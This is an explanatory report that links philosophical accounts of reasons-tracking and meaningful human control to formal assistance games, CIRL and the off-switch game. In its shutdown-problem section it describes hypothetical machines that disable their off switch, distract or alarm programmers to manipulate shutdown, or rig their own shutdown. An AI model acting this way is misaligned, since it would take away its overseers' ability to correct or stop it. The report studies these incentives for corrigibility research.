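# Assistance games and the off-switch game as formal models of tracking human reasons

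## What it means for a machine to track human reasons

An assistance game is a mathematical model of a machine that tries to satisfy a person's preferences but starts out not knowing them and has to learn them from what she does. The off-switch game is a smaller model of the same family. In it, the machine can act at once or wait and give the person a chance to switch it off, and one can derive the conditions under which waiting is the better choice. Philosophers who write about human control of automated systems have a requirement that sounds similar, called tracking, which is that a system's behaviour should change when the relevant human reasons change. Whether the models capture tracking depends on what it means to track a reason.

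In an example from Stuart Russell's book *Human Compatible* (2019), an assistant is about to book its user an expensive hotel she may not want. *Off-Switching Not Guaranteed* (Neth, 2025) retells it with a user, Alice, and an assistant, Rob, that is unsure how much she would enjoy the room. Rob can book without asking, do nothing, or propose the booking and wait for Alice to approve or reject it. If Alice presses a button to reject it and Rob drops the plan, Rob has responded to the button press. But Alice also had a reason for pressing it, perhaps that the room costs more than her employer will refund, or that her sister has offered her a bed.

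Two assistants can act the same way on a given evening but differ in what they would have done if Alice's reasons had been different. Both may propose the hotel, receive a rejection and stop, so no one could tell them apart from a record of that evening. But one drops any plan that is rejected, and would propose the same hotel again next week. The other would have picked a cheaper room if the employer's limit had been lower, and no room at all if the sister had made her offer in time.

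### Guidance control

Fischer and Ravizza (1998), in *Moral Responsibility for Actions*, a chapter of their book *Responsibility and Control*, used differences of this kind to explain when a person is morally responsible for her actions. On their view, the control that matters for responsibility is guidance control. Fischer (2006), in *The Free Will Revolution (Continued)*, contrasts it with regulative control, which a person has if she could genuinely have chosen and done otherwise. Guidance control does not require that ability and concerns the process that actually led to the action. Other possible situations matter only because they help describe that process, just as saying that a glass would break if it fell describes the glass while it sits on the shelf. This makes the idea easier to apply to machines than most theories of free will, since a program that always runs the same way on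 the same input still has dispositions.

According to *A Problem for Guidance Control* (Todd and Tognazzini, 2008), an agent exercises guidance control of an action if and only if the action comes from a mechanism that is the agent's own and is moderately reasons-responsive. A mechanism is the process that leads to the action, such as ordinary deliberation. It becomes the agent's own when she takes responsibility for it. According to Fischer, this happens during moral education, as she comes to believe that her choices make a difference to the world and that other people may fairly respond to her with praise or blame. Someone who acts as a result of brainwashing does not meet the ownership condition.

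Moderate reasons-responsiveness combines receptivity, the capacity to recognise reasons, with reactivity, the capacity to act on the reasons one recognises. It requires regular receptivity, including receptivity to some moral reasons, and at least weak reactivity.

Todd and Tognazzini explain regular receptivity with the example of someone who buys a concert ticket for $50. The buyer is regularly receptive only if there are possible situations in which she has sufficient reason to keep her money, deliberates in the same way as she actually did, and recognises that reason. If the ticket had cost $5 million, for example, she would have seen that this was too much. These situations must also form an understandable pattern. A buyer who would see that $5 million is too much but see nothing wrong with $6 million is not regularly receptive.

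Weak reactivity requires far less. There need only be one possible situation in which the same kind of mechanism operates and the agent recognises a sufficient reason to do otherwise, then does otherwise for that reason. Fischer and Ravizza argue that responsibility places stricter demands on recognising reasons than on reacting to them. They defend the weaker requirement by claiming that reactivity is "all of a piece", meaning that a mechanism that can react to one reason to do otherwise can react to any of them.

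Fischer and Ravizza (2000), in *Replies*, respond to a case from the philosopher Alfred Mele that shows how low the bar is. Fred's agoraphobia is so severe that he has not left his house in ten years, and he missed his daughter's wedding because of it. Only a raging fire in the house would have got him out. That one possibility makes his mechanism weakly reactive, and Fischer and Ravizza accept that Fred is morally responsible for staying at home. They add that he need not be blameworthy, which is a separate judgement, and that a strong urge differs from an irresistible one. This is a reasonable defence of a theory meant to separate agents from puppets, but weak reactivity is far too lenient a standard for machines. An assistant that would book the hotel against every wish of Alice's, and would hold back only if the building were on fire, is weakly reactive too. The "all of a piece" claim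 also looks weaker for software, because a programmer can add one exception to a program without changing the rest of its behaviour. Todd and Tognazzini note that many commentators have criticised the claim even for human agents.

Todd and Tognazzini also find a gap in the receptivity requirement. They imagine Tony, who slaps you in the face to amuse a friend. Tony can recognise anyone else's pain as a reason not to slap them, but inexplicably he cannot recognise yours. Receptivity need not be perfect, so Tony seems to pass the test, even though he could not have recognised the one reason against slapping you. If Fischer and Ravizza reply that Tony fails because so odd a pattern is not understandable, then he is also not responsible for slapping someone else, Jessica, even though he recognises that her pain matters.

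It would not be enough to assume that anyone who can recognise one reason of a given type can recognise every reason of that type, because Tony might be blind to a whole type, such as all reasons to do with pain. Todd and Tognazzini therefore propose an additional requirement, that the agent be able to recognise the reason actually present. Similarly, in the hotel example, an assistant might respond sensibly to price, dates and location but have no way to register that Alice cannot climb stairs, which is all that matters on this occasion.

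### From persons to systems

Guidance control was extended to machines through the debate on autonomous weapons. Campaigners and many governments agreed that such weapons should stay under "meaningful human control", but they lacked a detailed account of what the phrase meant. In *Meaningful Human Control over Autonomous Systems*, Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven (2018) based one on Fischer and Ravizza's theory. They treat the weapon, its operators and the interfaces between them as parts of one extended process through which people act. In the original theory a single person both has the reasons and performs the action, but in a human-machine system much of the behaviour comes from a device, so the theory has to specify how that behaviour is linked to people's reasons.

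For the link, Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven turned to Robert Nozick's theory of knowledge. Nozick wanted to explain why a belief can be true and well justified and still fall short of knowledge. Their example is a television viewer who sees Federer serve for the Wimbledon title against Nadal, switches off, and concludes that Federer has won. In fact rain had stopped play and the broadcaster was showing the previous year's final. Federer did go on to win, so the viewer is right, but only by luck. Nozick's remedy is to add two conditionals about what the person would believe:

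- If the statement were false, she would not believe it.
- If the statement were true, she would believe it.

The viewer fails the first, because she would have believed in Federer's victory even if he had lost.

Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven then replace the believer with a detection system. Suppose the statement is that children are present at a military target. A system that tracks this fact would report children if they were there and would not if they weren't. A probabilistic system can also count as tracking the fact, though someone has to set a threshold of reliability that is reasonable for its purpose.

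Besides the relevant facts, the system must track the relevant moral reasons of the people who deploy it, so that its behaviour would change if those reasons did. A system can track the facts without tracking the reasons, as a weapon would if it detected every child and fired anyway. A weapon with a firm rule against firing on children, but a camera that mistook them for soldiers, would fail to track the facts and therefore, in practice, the reasons too.

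Cavalcante Siebert, Lupetti and colleagues (2021), in *Meaningful human control*, compare tracking to the mercury in a thermometer, which rises and falls with the temperature of the room. The mercury should not move if only the humidity changes. Similarly, a system that tracks a reason must not change its behavior when only irrelevant things change.

Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven describe a classifier that sorted photographs of wolves from photographs of huskies without tracking wolves. It gave good results by using the background, because the wolves in its training pictures stood in snow and the huskies did not. It would have labelled a husky in the snow as a wolf. To track wolves, it would have to apply the label to wolves and withhold it from huskies across a great variety of settings, including snow and green vegetation.

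Their retelling makes the fault sound like an accident, but Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2016) produced it on purpose in the original experiment, reported in *Why Should I Trust You?* They chose 20 training images by hand so that every wolf had snow behind it and no husky did. On 60 further images, the classifier relied on snow, or a light patch at the bottom, regardless of the animal's colour or pose. The researchers then showed ten of its predictions, eight of them correct, to 27 graduate students who had taken a course in machine learning. Ten students trusted the classifier to work in the real world, and 12 mentioned snow as something it might be using. After the students had seen explanations of the individual predictions, three still trusted it and 25 mentioned snow. The sample is small, but more than a third of these trained students had trusted a classifier with a glaring fault on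 the basis of mostly correct predictions. An assistant with a good record of bookings could have a similar fault.

Tracking is the first of two conditions in Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven's account. The second, tracing, requires that at least one person involved in the system's design or use be in a position to understand its capabilities and possible effects, and to understand that others may legitimately hold her responsible for those effects.

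The tracking condition requires a system to respond to human reasons but does not specify whose. A system can be under meaningful human control without always following its operator, so long as it sufficiently tracks the relevant reasons of other people involved, such as designers or legislators. The reasons need not be good ones. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven describe a commander who uses a weapon for an unlawful attack, knowing that it cannot comply with the laws of war. In their view, the weapon tracks her reasons and she is to blame. They also say that the word "relevant" makes the condition partly normative, because someone has to decide which norms and values the system should follow. These claims are hard to reconcile unless relevance depends on a person's role and not on the merit of her reasons.

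*Reasons underdetermination in meaningful human control* (Kozlovski, 2025) observes that writers in this field use "moral reason" as a placeholder for goals, plans, norms, intentions and values. It breaks tracking into three tasks: identifying the relevant reasons, weighing them against one another, and acting on the balance. This leaves open, among other questions, whether the reasons are motivating ones, which move a person to act, or normative ones, which actually count for or against an act.

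### Proximal and distal reasons

One person can have several reasons for the same act, and a system may respond to some of them and miss others. *Meaningful human control as reason-responsiveness* (Mecacci and Santoni de Sio, 2019) orders reasons by how closely they bear on a system's behaviour. When a driver turns right, her intention to steer right is a proximal reason and her plan to get home safely is a distal one. Distal reasons are usually more complex, and they affect the system's behaviour through more proximal ones. The norms of a society, such as traffic law, are more distal still.

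Only relative distance matters on this scale, so a rover on Mars that carries out a steering command about 14 minutes late is still responding to a proximal reason. People often have a distal reason without any proximal ones, as when a taxi passenger wants to reach the station but has no view about any particular turn.

Mecacci and Santoni de Sio apply the distinction to a fatal crash in 2016, in which a Tesla Model S in "autopilot" mode hit a lorry crossing the road that its sensors had failed to recognise. The car did respond to the driver's proximal reasons, since it would have stopped if he had braked in time. But he also intended to reach his destination safely, and the car could not act on that intention. Besides missing the lorry, it did not detect that the driver was in no state to intervene, so it did not slow down and pull into the emergency lane. Mecacci and Santoni de Sio conclude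 that working controls are not enough for meaningful human control.

An off switch is the same kind of control as a brake pedal. A machine that always obeys it responds to a proximal reason, the human's intention to stop it now. This is very valuable, but the machine can do it without responding at all to the distal reason behind that intention. In Alice's case, the rejection is proximal, and her budget or her sister's offer is distal.

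### Preferences and beliefs as numbers

The formal models represent what a human wants with utility, a number that measures how good an outcome is for her. She prefers outcomes with higher utility. The hotel's utility is a single number that takes into account price, comfort and the sister's spare bed.

The robot, which is the models' usual name for the artificial agent whether or not it has a body, does not know this figure. It has beliefs about it, in the form of probabilities. Its prior consists of the probabilities it assigns before it observes anything. The expected utility of an action is the average of the utilities the action might have, with each weighted by its probability, and the robot picks the action for which this average is highest. When evidence comes in, the robot revises its probabilities by Bayesian updating, or conditionalization. The new probability of a hypothesis A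 after evidence E is the old probability of A and E together, divided by the old probability of E:

p(A | E) = p(A and E) / p(E)

In an example with invented numbers, Rob's prior gives a probability of 0.75 that Alice would like the hotel, in which case booking it has a utility of 20, and 0.25 that she would dislike it, in which case booking it has a utility of −40. Doing nothing has a utility of zero. The expected utility of booking is 0.75 × 20 + 0.25 × (−40) = 5, so Rob should book if his only options are booking and doing nothing.

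Then Rob sees Alice looking through a list of cheap hotels. In Rob's model, she would do this with probability 0.2 if she liked the expensive hotel and 0.6 if she did not. The probability that she likes it and browses is 0.75 × 0.2 = 0.15, and the probability that she dislikes it and browses is also 0.25 × 0.6 = 0.15, so each hypothesis now has a probability of 0.5. The expected utility of booking has fallen to 0.5 × 20 + 0.5 × (−40) = −10, so Rob should not book the hotel.

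Alice's reasons influenced Rob's action in four steps. They affected what she did, Rob observed it, the observation changed Rob's probabilities, and the change was large enough to make a different action best. Any of these steps can fail. If, in Rob's model, Alice browsed cheap hotels equally often whatever she wanted, the same observation would not have changed Rob's probabilities. Booking is the better option as long as the probability that she likes the hotel is above two thirds, so weaker evidence that lowered it from 0.75 to 0.7 would have changed Rob's belief but not its action.

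All this assumes that expected utility is a sensible way to describe an artificial agent. Neth grants the assumption for the sake of argument, but notes that nothing in the transformer, the architecture behind today's large language models, obviously corresponds to such a decision rule. A theorem about the off-switch game therefore applies primarily to agents that follow the rule.

### Four questions for the models

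The following test is original to this report. It adapts the above accounts of receptivity, reactivity and tracking for use in a mathematical model.

1. Does the robot's belief change when the human's reasons change? This is the counterpart of receptivity. One gives the human in the model different reasons, holds the rest fixed, and checks whether the robot ends up with different probabilities.
2. Does its action change? This is the counterpart of reactivity, and the answer can differ from the answer to the first question in either direction. A robot could learn exactly what Alice wants and book anyway, or stop at every rejection and learn nothing from any of them.
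3. Over how wide a range of circumstances? A single one satisfies Fischer and Ravizza's definition of weak reactivity, which is how Fred passes. Tony and the snow classifier do well in many cases and fail where the reason actually present is one they cannot register, so the range has to include the cases that matter.
4. Whose reasons, and of what kind, does the model represent? The human in the model may stand for one user or for many people with a stake in the outcome. Her reasons may be proximal or distal, and motivating or normative.

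Not every model bears on all four. A game with only one human in it, for instance, settles by assumption whose reasons count.

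## The cooperative game in which a robot learns its goal from a human

In the hotel example, Rob learned something about Alice by watching her look through a list of cheap hotels. Alice was only shopping and took no account of Rob. If she had known that Rob was watching and would act on what it saw, she might have done something more informative. *Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) introduced a model of the same name, abbreviated CIRL, in which the human and the robot each take the other into account. Most later work on assistance games starts from this model.

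Cooperative inverse reinforcement learning takes its name from inverse reinforcement learning, in which a program watches a person act, assumes that she pursues her goal effectively, and infers what the goal is. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues point out two flaws in using this method alone to give robots their goals. A robot that watched her get coffee every morning and adopted her goal as its own would want coffee for itself, when it should want her to have coffee. The method also assumes that she acts as efficiently as she would if nobody were watching, which rules out teaching. Someone teaching a robot to make coffee would do better to show it where the spare beans are than to make one cup as fast as possible.

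### The parts of the game

A CIRL game consists of:

- a set of states, each of which describes the world at one moment;
- a set of actions for the human and another for the robot;
- transition probabilities, which give the chance of each next state, given the current state and both players' actions;
- a set of possible reward parameters, one of which, θ, describes what the human wants, and which only she observes;
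- a reward function, which assigns a number to each combination of state, human action and robot action, and which depends on θ;
- a prior over the starting state and θ, which both players know;
- a discount factor between 0 and 1, which sets how much later rewards count.

The game starts with a state and a value of θ drawn at random from the prior. At each step, both players see the state, choose their actions and see what the other did. Each player's policy, the rule for choosing actions, can depend on the states and actions so far, but only the human's can also depend on θ.

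The human's true θ determines the reward, which both players share, so the robot gains nothing by acting on a flattering but false estimate of what she wants. Both players gain when the human teaches and the robot learns, although the reward function has no term for either.

θ stays the same throughout the game, so the model has no way to represent a human who changes her mind halfway through.

### Why one planner is enough

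Cooperative games in which several players hold private information are hard to solve because each player has to reason about what the others have seen and what they will infer from it. The running time of general methods grows doubly exponentially with the size of the problem. CIRL games are easier because θ is the only private information.

The game can be turned into a problem for one decision-maker, an imaginary coordinator who sees everything that both players see, but not θ. Because θ is hidden from the coordinator, the problem is a partially observable Markov decision process, or POMDP. At each step the coordinator gives the robot an action and gives the human a rule that assigns an action to every possible θ. She takes the action the rule assigns to her own θ, and the coordinator uses her action to revise its probabilities for θ. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues proved that for every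 pair of policies in the game, the coordinator has a policy that earns the same total reward. The players can therefore do as well as possible with a robot that considers only the current state and its belief about θ, which contains everything useful in the history.

The reduced problem is still large because the coordinator chooses among rules. With three human actions and ten possible values of θ, it must consider 3¹⁰ = 59,049 rules at each step. Malik, Palaniappan and colleagues (2018), in *An Efficient, Generalized Bellman Update For Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, used the human's full information to shrink the calculation by an exponential factor. Their method also allows for a human who is not perfectly rational. In the larger games they could now solve, the human taught through her actions and the robot interpreted them as teaching.

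### Paperclips and staples

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues illustrate teaching with a game in which a human and a robot make office supplies. The human first makes two staples, two paperclips or one of each. The robot sees what she made and then makes 90 staples, 90 paperclips or 50 of each. A paperclip is worth θ to her and a staple is worth 1 − θ. The robot's prior over θ is uniform from 0 to 1.

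A human who simply chooses the most valuable items makes two staples if θ is below a half and two paperclips if it is above. She makes one of each only if θ is exactly a half. If the robot expects this and sees two staples, it concludes that θ is between 0 and 0.5, with an average of 0.25. It then makes 90 staples, because their expected value is 90 × 0.75 = 67.5, compared with 50 for making 50 of each. If it sees one of each, it makes 50 of each.

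A human who knows how the robot will respond can count the robot's output as part of the result of her own choice:

| Human makes | Robot then makes | Total value to the human |
|---|---|---|
| 2 staples | 90 staples | 92(1 − θ) |
| 1 of each | 50 of each | 51 |
| 2 paperclips | 90 paperclips | 92θ |

The mixed choice is best for her when 51 is at least 92(1 − θ) and at least 92θ, which holds for θ between 41/92 and 51/92 (about 0.446 and 0.554). If θ is 0.49, for example, two staples are worth 1.02 to her and one of each is worth 1, so mixing loses her 0.02 on her own turn. But the robot then makes a batch worth 50 instead of 45.9, so the total rises from 46.92 to 51.

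This proves that the best way to act alone is not always the best way to act in front of a learner. The average benefit in this game is small because only people who are nearly indifferent should change what they do. Averaged over the prior, the total rises from 69 to about 69.3.

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues found a clearer benefit in a simulated navigation task, where the robot watched a demonstration on a grid and then had to find its own way to valuable squares. A demonstrator that only tried to maximize reward went straight to the best square and stayed there, so the robot learned little about the rest of the grid. A demonstrator that chose its route to be instructive visited both valuable areas. Across 500 randomly drawn reward functions, the robot estimated the rewards more accurately and performed better after instructive demonstrations. No people took part, so the experiment shows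 how a good teacher would act but not whether people teach that way.

In the same task, the robot learned best when it expected the demonstrator to be fairly but not perfectly rational. If it expected random behaviour, it learned nothing from what it saw. If it expected perfection, many different reward functions predicted the same route, so it could not distinguish between them.

Teaching works only if both players interpret the actions in the same way. In the paperclip game, they could also use a reversed code, in which making two paperclips means "make staples". A human who wanted only staples would still get 90 from the robot and lose just the two she could have made herself, and neither player could do better by switching codes unilaterally. But if she uses the ordinary code and the robot uses the reversed one, she makes two staples and receives 90 paperclips. The coordinator in the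 proof prevents this mismatch by giving both players their policies in advance. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues acknowledge that nobody can program a person this way, and they leave open how two independent players would arrive at matching policies.

### From what the human wants to what the robot does

The steps that led from Alice's reasons to Rob's action have a counterpart in a CIRL game:

θ → human's action → robot's belief → robot's action

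Receptivity covers the links from θ to the robot's belief, and reactivity covers the last link.

The robot's receptivity therefore depends partly on the human. A human who simply acts well takes the same action whether θ is 0.49 or 0.1, but one who teaches takes different actions, so the robot can distinguish the two preferences. It still cannot distinguish 0.1 from 0.4, because her three possible actions can produce only three different beliefs. This does no harm in this game, since 90 staples is the best batch for both.

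The model assumes reactivity, because the robot always takes the action with the highest expected reward. In the paperclip game, that action depends only on the average θ under the robot's belief. The robot makes staples if the average is below 4/9, paperclips if it is above 5/9, and 50 of each in between. A robot certain that θ is 0.5 therefore does the same as one that thinks the human wants either only staples or only paperclips and considers both equally likely. This is correct for a robot that has no further chance to learn. If it could wait for the human's decision, as in the off-switch game, the difference between these two beliefs would matter a great deal.

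### Reading an action as a lesson

A robot's belief about its goal can shift toward the truth but not far enough to help the human. Lazarski and Fernández Fisac (2026), in *Corrigible Assistance in One Round*, show this with an example in which a human and a robot build one of two shapes from four blocks. Two blocks are already stacked. Shape A needs two more at the side, while shape B needs one at the side and one on top. The human places the third block and the robot places the fourth.

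Suppose the person wants A and the robot gives A a probability of 0.2. She puts her block at the side. Anyone who wanted A and was working alone would do this, whereas someone who wanted B would do it half the time, because B can be finished in either order. If the robot reads her action literally, as that of a person working alone, its new probability for A is

0.2 × 1 / (0.2 × 1 + 0.8 × 0.5) = 1/3

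B is still more likely, so the robot puts its block on top and completes B. If she had put her block on top, the robot would have been sure that she wanted B and would have put its own at the side. She gets B whatever she does. The same happens whenever the robot starts with a probability below one third for A, however rational it takes her to be. Its belief is receptive to her preference, but in all these cases its action does not help her achieve it.

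Lazarski and Fernández Fisac's solution is a robot that assumes she is teaching. It models her as acting for a literal robot that occasionally makes mistakes. If she wanted B, she would put her block on top, because that would leave the literal robot least uncertain about her goal. The robot therefore infers from a block at the side that she wants A. If it assumes she is perfectly rational, its probability for A rises to 1 from any starting value above zero, and it completes A.

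Lazarski and Fernández Fisac prove that a single round of this reasoning yields an optimal pair of policies in what they call action-separable games. In these games, the reasoning gives each possible goal its own signalling actions, and the human loses no reward by signalling. A computer can check whether a game qualifies, and find the policies, in time proportional to the product of the numbers of goals, human actions and robot actions. This is fast, but the class is narrow. It excludes the paperclip game, because three actions cannot separate infinitely many values of θ.

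They call their robot corrigible, meaning that the human can correct it, and argue that it responds better to her even if its model of her is inaccurate. But in their own example, the robot can do worse. A person who wants B and is not thinking about the robot will put her block at the side half the time. The robot that assumes she is teaching it then concludes that she wants A and spoils the shape. The literal robot, starting from the same probability of 0.2, would have completed it. The assumption therefore shifts control from people who don't know the code to people who do.

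### Preferences that change between rounds

*Provably Optimal Learning Algorithms for Assistance Games* (Ananthakrishnan, Bedaywi and colleagues, 2026) studies a repeated game in which the human's preference can change from round to round. Alice, for example, may want a good hotel this month and a cheap one next month. In each round, she sees her current preference and acts, the assistant sees only her action and responds, and both receive a reward. They start without a shared code and have to develop one. Unlike the robot in CIRL, the assistant sees the reward after each round, so it can learn from results as well as from her behaviour.

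The difficulty is again the number of possible policies. With ten preferences and three actions for each player, there are 3¹⁰ × 3³, or about 1.6 million, pairs of fixed policies. Ananthakrishnan and colleagues avoid searching them all by showing that the problem has diminishing returns, meaning that another useful response adds less when the assistant already has more of them. They give the first efficient learning algorithms for repeated assistance games with a proven performance guarantee. Over many rounds, the average reward approaches at least 1 − 1/e, or about 63%, of what the best fixed pair of policies would have received. They also prove that no efficient algorithm can guarantee a larger share, unless a widely held assumption in complexity theory is false.

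In their solution, the human changes her code rarely and the assistant adapts quickly when she does. This is sensible advice, but the proof requires the human to follow a prescribed learning algorithm, which ordinary users will not do. The guarantee also assumes that the sequence of preferences does not depend on what happens in the game. Ananthakrishnan and colleagues prove that learning has fundamental limits when preferences respond to earlier rounds. The guarantee therefore does not cover an assistant that changes its user's tastes by what it shows her.

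### Building houses in Minecraft

Earlier experiments on assistance games used about ten possible goals, or not many more. *AssistanceZero* (Laidlaw, Bronstein and colleagues, 2025) uses a version of the video game Minecraft with more than 10⁴⁰⁰ possible goals. A human and an assistant build a house in a grid of 11 × 10 × 10 cells, each of which holds one of ten block types, including air. Only the human sees the house plan, which plays the role of θ. Both players gain a point for each correct placement or removal of a block and lose a point for each incorrect one. The plans come from houses that people had designed in Minecraft, some of which the researchers set aside for testing.

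Laidlaw and colleagues first fixed a model of the human, which turns the game into a POMDP for the assistant, and trained the assistant with PPO, a standard trial-and-error learning algorithm. The assistant mostly learned to do nothing. Early in training, nearly every block it placed was wrong, and the shared score also changed with the human's actions, so the assistant got little information about its own. Even the best version built only 7% of the house. That version rewarded the assistant only for its own actions, which they warn could be dangerous because an assistant could then gain by stopping the human from acting so that it can act in her place.

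The paper's own algorithm, AssistanceZero, separates working out the goal from deciding what to do. It extends AlphaZero, which mastered chess and Go. A neural network uses the history of the game to predict which block belongs in each cell and what the human will do next. A search procedure uses these predictions to simulate possible sequences of moves and pick a good one. In effect, the algorithm trains receptivity and reactivity separately, whereas PPO had to learn both from one noisy score. With the same simulated human, the AssistanceZero assistant built 27% of the house and reduced the human's actions from 200 to 158.

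The assistant's predictions depend on how the simulated human behaves, so Laidlaw and colleagues compared eight human models:

- Two learned to build houses by maximising reward. They worked much faster than real people and predicted their actions badly.
- Three imitated recordings of five people over 18 building sessions. They predicted individual actions well, but small errors accumulated and they built too slowly.
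- Three combined imitation with planning. They predicted people's actions nearly as well as the imitators did and built at about a human pace.

The models that combined imitation with planning produced the best assistants, and the reward maximisers produced the worst. This is evidence against assuming that people are rational or nearly so, at least when training an assistant that has to interpret their actions.

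Laidlaw and colleagues then compared their method with two others that resemble ordinary ways of training AI assistants. In one, a network learned to predict human building moves, much as a code-completion tool predicts what a programmer will type. In the other, the same network received further training to imitate an expert human assistant. The results with their best human model were:

| Assistant | House completed | Human's actions | Built by assistant |
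|---|---|---|---|
| None | 90.0% | 245 | – |
| Prediction only | 89.8% | 240 | 2.3% |
| Imitation of an expert | 90.4% | 241 | 2.9% |
| Assistance game | 92.6% | 179 | 26.0% |

The experiment did not include reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), in which people rate a model's outputs and the model learns to produce outputs they rate highly. RLHF would have required people to judge single moves, such as a step to the left, that mean little in isolation. The experiment therefore does not settle whether assistance games do better than RLHF, the method they are most often proposed to replace.

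In a study, sixteen people each completed a practice round and then built the same house four times, once alone and once each with the imitation-trained assistant, the AssistanceZero assistant and an expert human. The order varied, and participants were not told which assistant was which. On average, they rated the AssistanceZero assistant's helpfulness at 3.1 out of 5, the imitation-trained assistant's at 1.7 and the human expert's at 4.0. They also needed significantly fewer building actions with AssistanceZero than alone.

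Participants were particularly impressed by how the assistant handled corrections. In one example, it built the walls too high, the person broke a single block, and the assistant removed the others at that height. An assistant that merely obeyed would have left the remaining blocks alone or put the broken one back. This assistant treated the correction as evidence about the whole plan, even though nobody had programmed a special rule for corrections. It therefore responded to the reason for the correction, which is more distal than the wish to remove one block. However, the evidence consists of examples and participants' comments, and the participants were following assigned plans, with no reasons of their own for wanting walls of a certain height.

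Laidlaw and colleagues suggest training language models in the same way, with chat messages as the actions. Ordinary language-model assistants do not keep explicit probabilities over what the user wants, but REVOIR, the system presented in *Rational Clarification by Assistive Agents via Value-of-Information Reasoning* (Nguyen-Hien, Teh and colleagues, 2026), does. A language model proposes several things the user might mean and weighs each against the conversation, and the system asks a question only if the answer is likely to improve the result by more than the penalty for asking. In simulated household tasks, REVOIR satisfied 56% to 59% of the user's hidden preferences, compared with 44% for a model fine-tuned to ask questions, and it asked about a fifth as many questions. Ordinary reasoning agents asked fewer questions as their reasoning effort increased, apparently because they used the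 extra effort to improve their answer to the request as they had first understood it. The robot in an assistance game also acts on its beliefs by definition, while a language model is not guaranteed to. In *The belief-action gap in language model agents*, Okcu, Wang and colleagues (2026) studied gpt-oss-20b, a small open-weight model, as it moved through a maze. In three of the failures they examined, the model chose to move into a wall even though, when asked separately, it correctly reported that the wall blocked its way.

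## The off-switch game with a rational human

The robots in the paperclip and block-building games learned from what the human did, but they could not propose an action and wait for her decision, and she could not stop them. The off-switch game is a small assistance game that adds both options. It grew out of the older problem that a machine with a fixed goal usually has a reason to avoid shutdown.

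### The shutdown problem

A robot sent to fetch coffee cannot do so if someone switches it off, so it has a reason to disable its off switch even if nobody gave it a survival instinct. The same is true of a machine with almost any other goal. A machine also has a reason to resist changes to its goal, because it will make less progress toward its current goal if it later pursues a different one. In *Corrigibility*, Soares, Fallenstein and colleagues (2015) asked how to build a machine that would accept correction despite these incentives.

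They studied the simplest form of correction, a shutdown button. The machine takes an action, its programmers either press the button or leave it alone, and the machine takes a second action. Its ordinary goal is a utility function that the programmers wrote as a first attempt and do not fully trust. Soares and colleagues wanted to modify this function so that the machine:

- shuts down if the programmers press the button;
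- does not try to prevent them from pressing it;
- does not press it itself or cause them to press it;
- builds other machines only if those also obey shutdown commands;
- otherwise pursues its ordinary goal.

An obvious approach is to reward the machine for shutting down, but the size of the reward matters. In an example with invented numbers, finishing a task is worth 10 to the machine, and the programmers will press the button with probability 0.4. The machine can distract them, which lowers this probability to 0.1, or alarm them, which raises it to 0.9. Either trick takes effort and reduces the value of the finished task to 9. The machine's expected utility is then:

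| Reward for shutting down | Leave programmers alone | Distract them | Alarm them |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 6 | 8.1 | 0.9 |
| 10 | 10 | 9.1 | 9.9 |
| 20 | 14 | 10.1 | 18.9 |

The machine distracts the programmers if the reward is too low and alarms them if it is too high. Soares and colleagues warn that a machine with too high a reward might do harm on purpose to make people press the button. A reward of 10 works here, but it would stop working if the machine's prospects changed, for example if it won the lottery.

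The reward therefore has to change with the machine's prospects. Soares and colleagues examined a version of an idea from Armstrong (2010), in *Utility indifference*, which adjusts the reward so that the machine does not care whether anyone presses the button. For each first action a, the adjustment is

f(a) = E[U_N | no press, a] − E[U_S | press, a]

where E stands for expected value, U_N is the utility function for the ordinary goal and U_S is one that rewards shutting down. If the programmers press the button, the machine receives U_S + f(a), so it expects the same utility either way. It will shut down on command, and it will not pay even a small cost to distract or alarm anyone.

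But this machine chooses its first action as if nobody would ever press the button. If it writes software for construction machinery, it will not accept any inconvenience to make the machinery halt on command. It can also gain by arranging its own shutdown. Suppose it gets 10 if a coin lands heads and nothing if it lands tails. If it only watches the toss, its expected utility is 5. If it builds an arm that presses the button on tails, the button stays unpressed only on heads, so its expected utility given no press is 10, and it builds the arm. Soares and colleagues knew of no utility function that met all five requirements.

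They also thought that making the machine uncertain about its utility function was unlikely to help. In their example, programmers tell a machine to maximize people's internal satisfaction and expect to correct it by saying that they are unhappy. The machine would try to learn whether opiates or stimulants satisfy people more, but it would still resist anyone who tried to stop it from drugging people.

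### The robot's three moves

Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues (2016), in *The Off-Switch Game*, nevertheless based their solution on uncertainty. Their robot tries to maximize the human's utility, does not know what that is, and treats her use of the off switch as evidence about it. The robot has one act in mind and moves first. It can:

- act at once and bypass the human, for instance by disabling the switch;
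- switch itself off;
- tell her what it proposes and wait, in which case she either allows the act or switches the robot off.

The value of the act to the human is U, and the value of switching off is set at zero. Both players receive the same payoff:

| Robot's move | If she would switch it off | If she would allow the act |
|---|---|---|
| Wait | 0 | U |
| Act at once | U | U |
| Switch itself off | 0 | 0 |

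The human knows U, and the robot has only a probability distribution over it. U depends on facts as well as tastes, so even if Rob knew Alice's tastes perfectly, it could misjudge the value of a hotel room because it didn't know her sister had offered her a bed. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues use the same point to explain why a robot that knew the human's utility function might still need an off switch.

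Let π(U) be the probability that the human allows an act of value U. The robot's incentive to defer is

Δ = E[π(U)U] − max{E[U], 0}

where E now averages over the robot's belief about U. The expected utility of waiting is E[π(U)U], because the act's value counts only if she allows it. The best the robot can do without asking is max{E[U], 0}, since it would act if it expected the act to be good and switch itself off if it expected the act to be bad. If Δ is positive, the robot does best to wait.

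### Why waiting is never worse

A rational human in this game allows the act if U is at least zero and switches the robot off if U is negative. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues prove that, with such a human, Δ is never negative. It is strictly positive if the robot thinks that the act might be good for her and might also be bad. The proof can be set out in four steps:

1. Let G be the probability that U is at least zero, multiplied by the average value of U in those cases. Let L be the probability that U is negative, multiplied by the average size of the loss. Neither G nor L can be negative.
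2. If the robot acts at once, its expected utility is G − L. If it switches itself off, it gets 0.
3. If it waits, its expected utility is G, because the human allows all the good acts and stops all the bad ones.
4. Therefore Δ = G − max{G − L, 0}, which equals the smaller of G and L.

The smaller of two nonnegative numbers is also nonnegative, which proves the first claim. It is positive only if both numbers are positive, which requires the robot to assign some probability to U being positive and some to U being negative.

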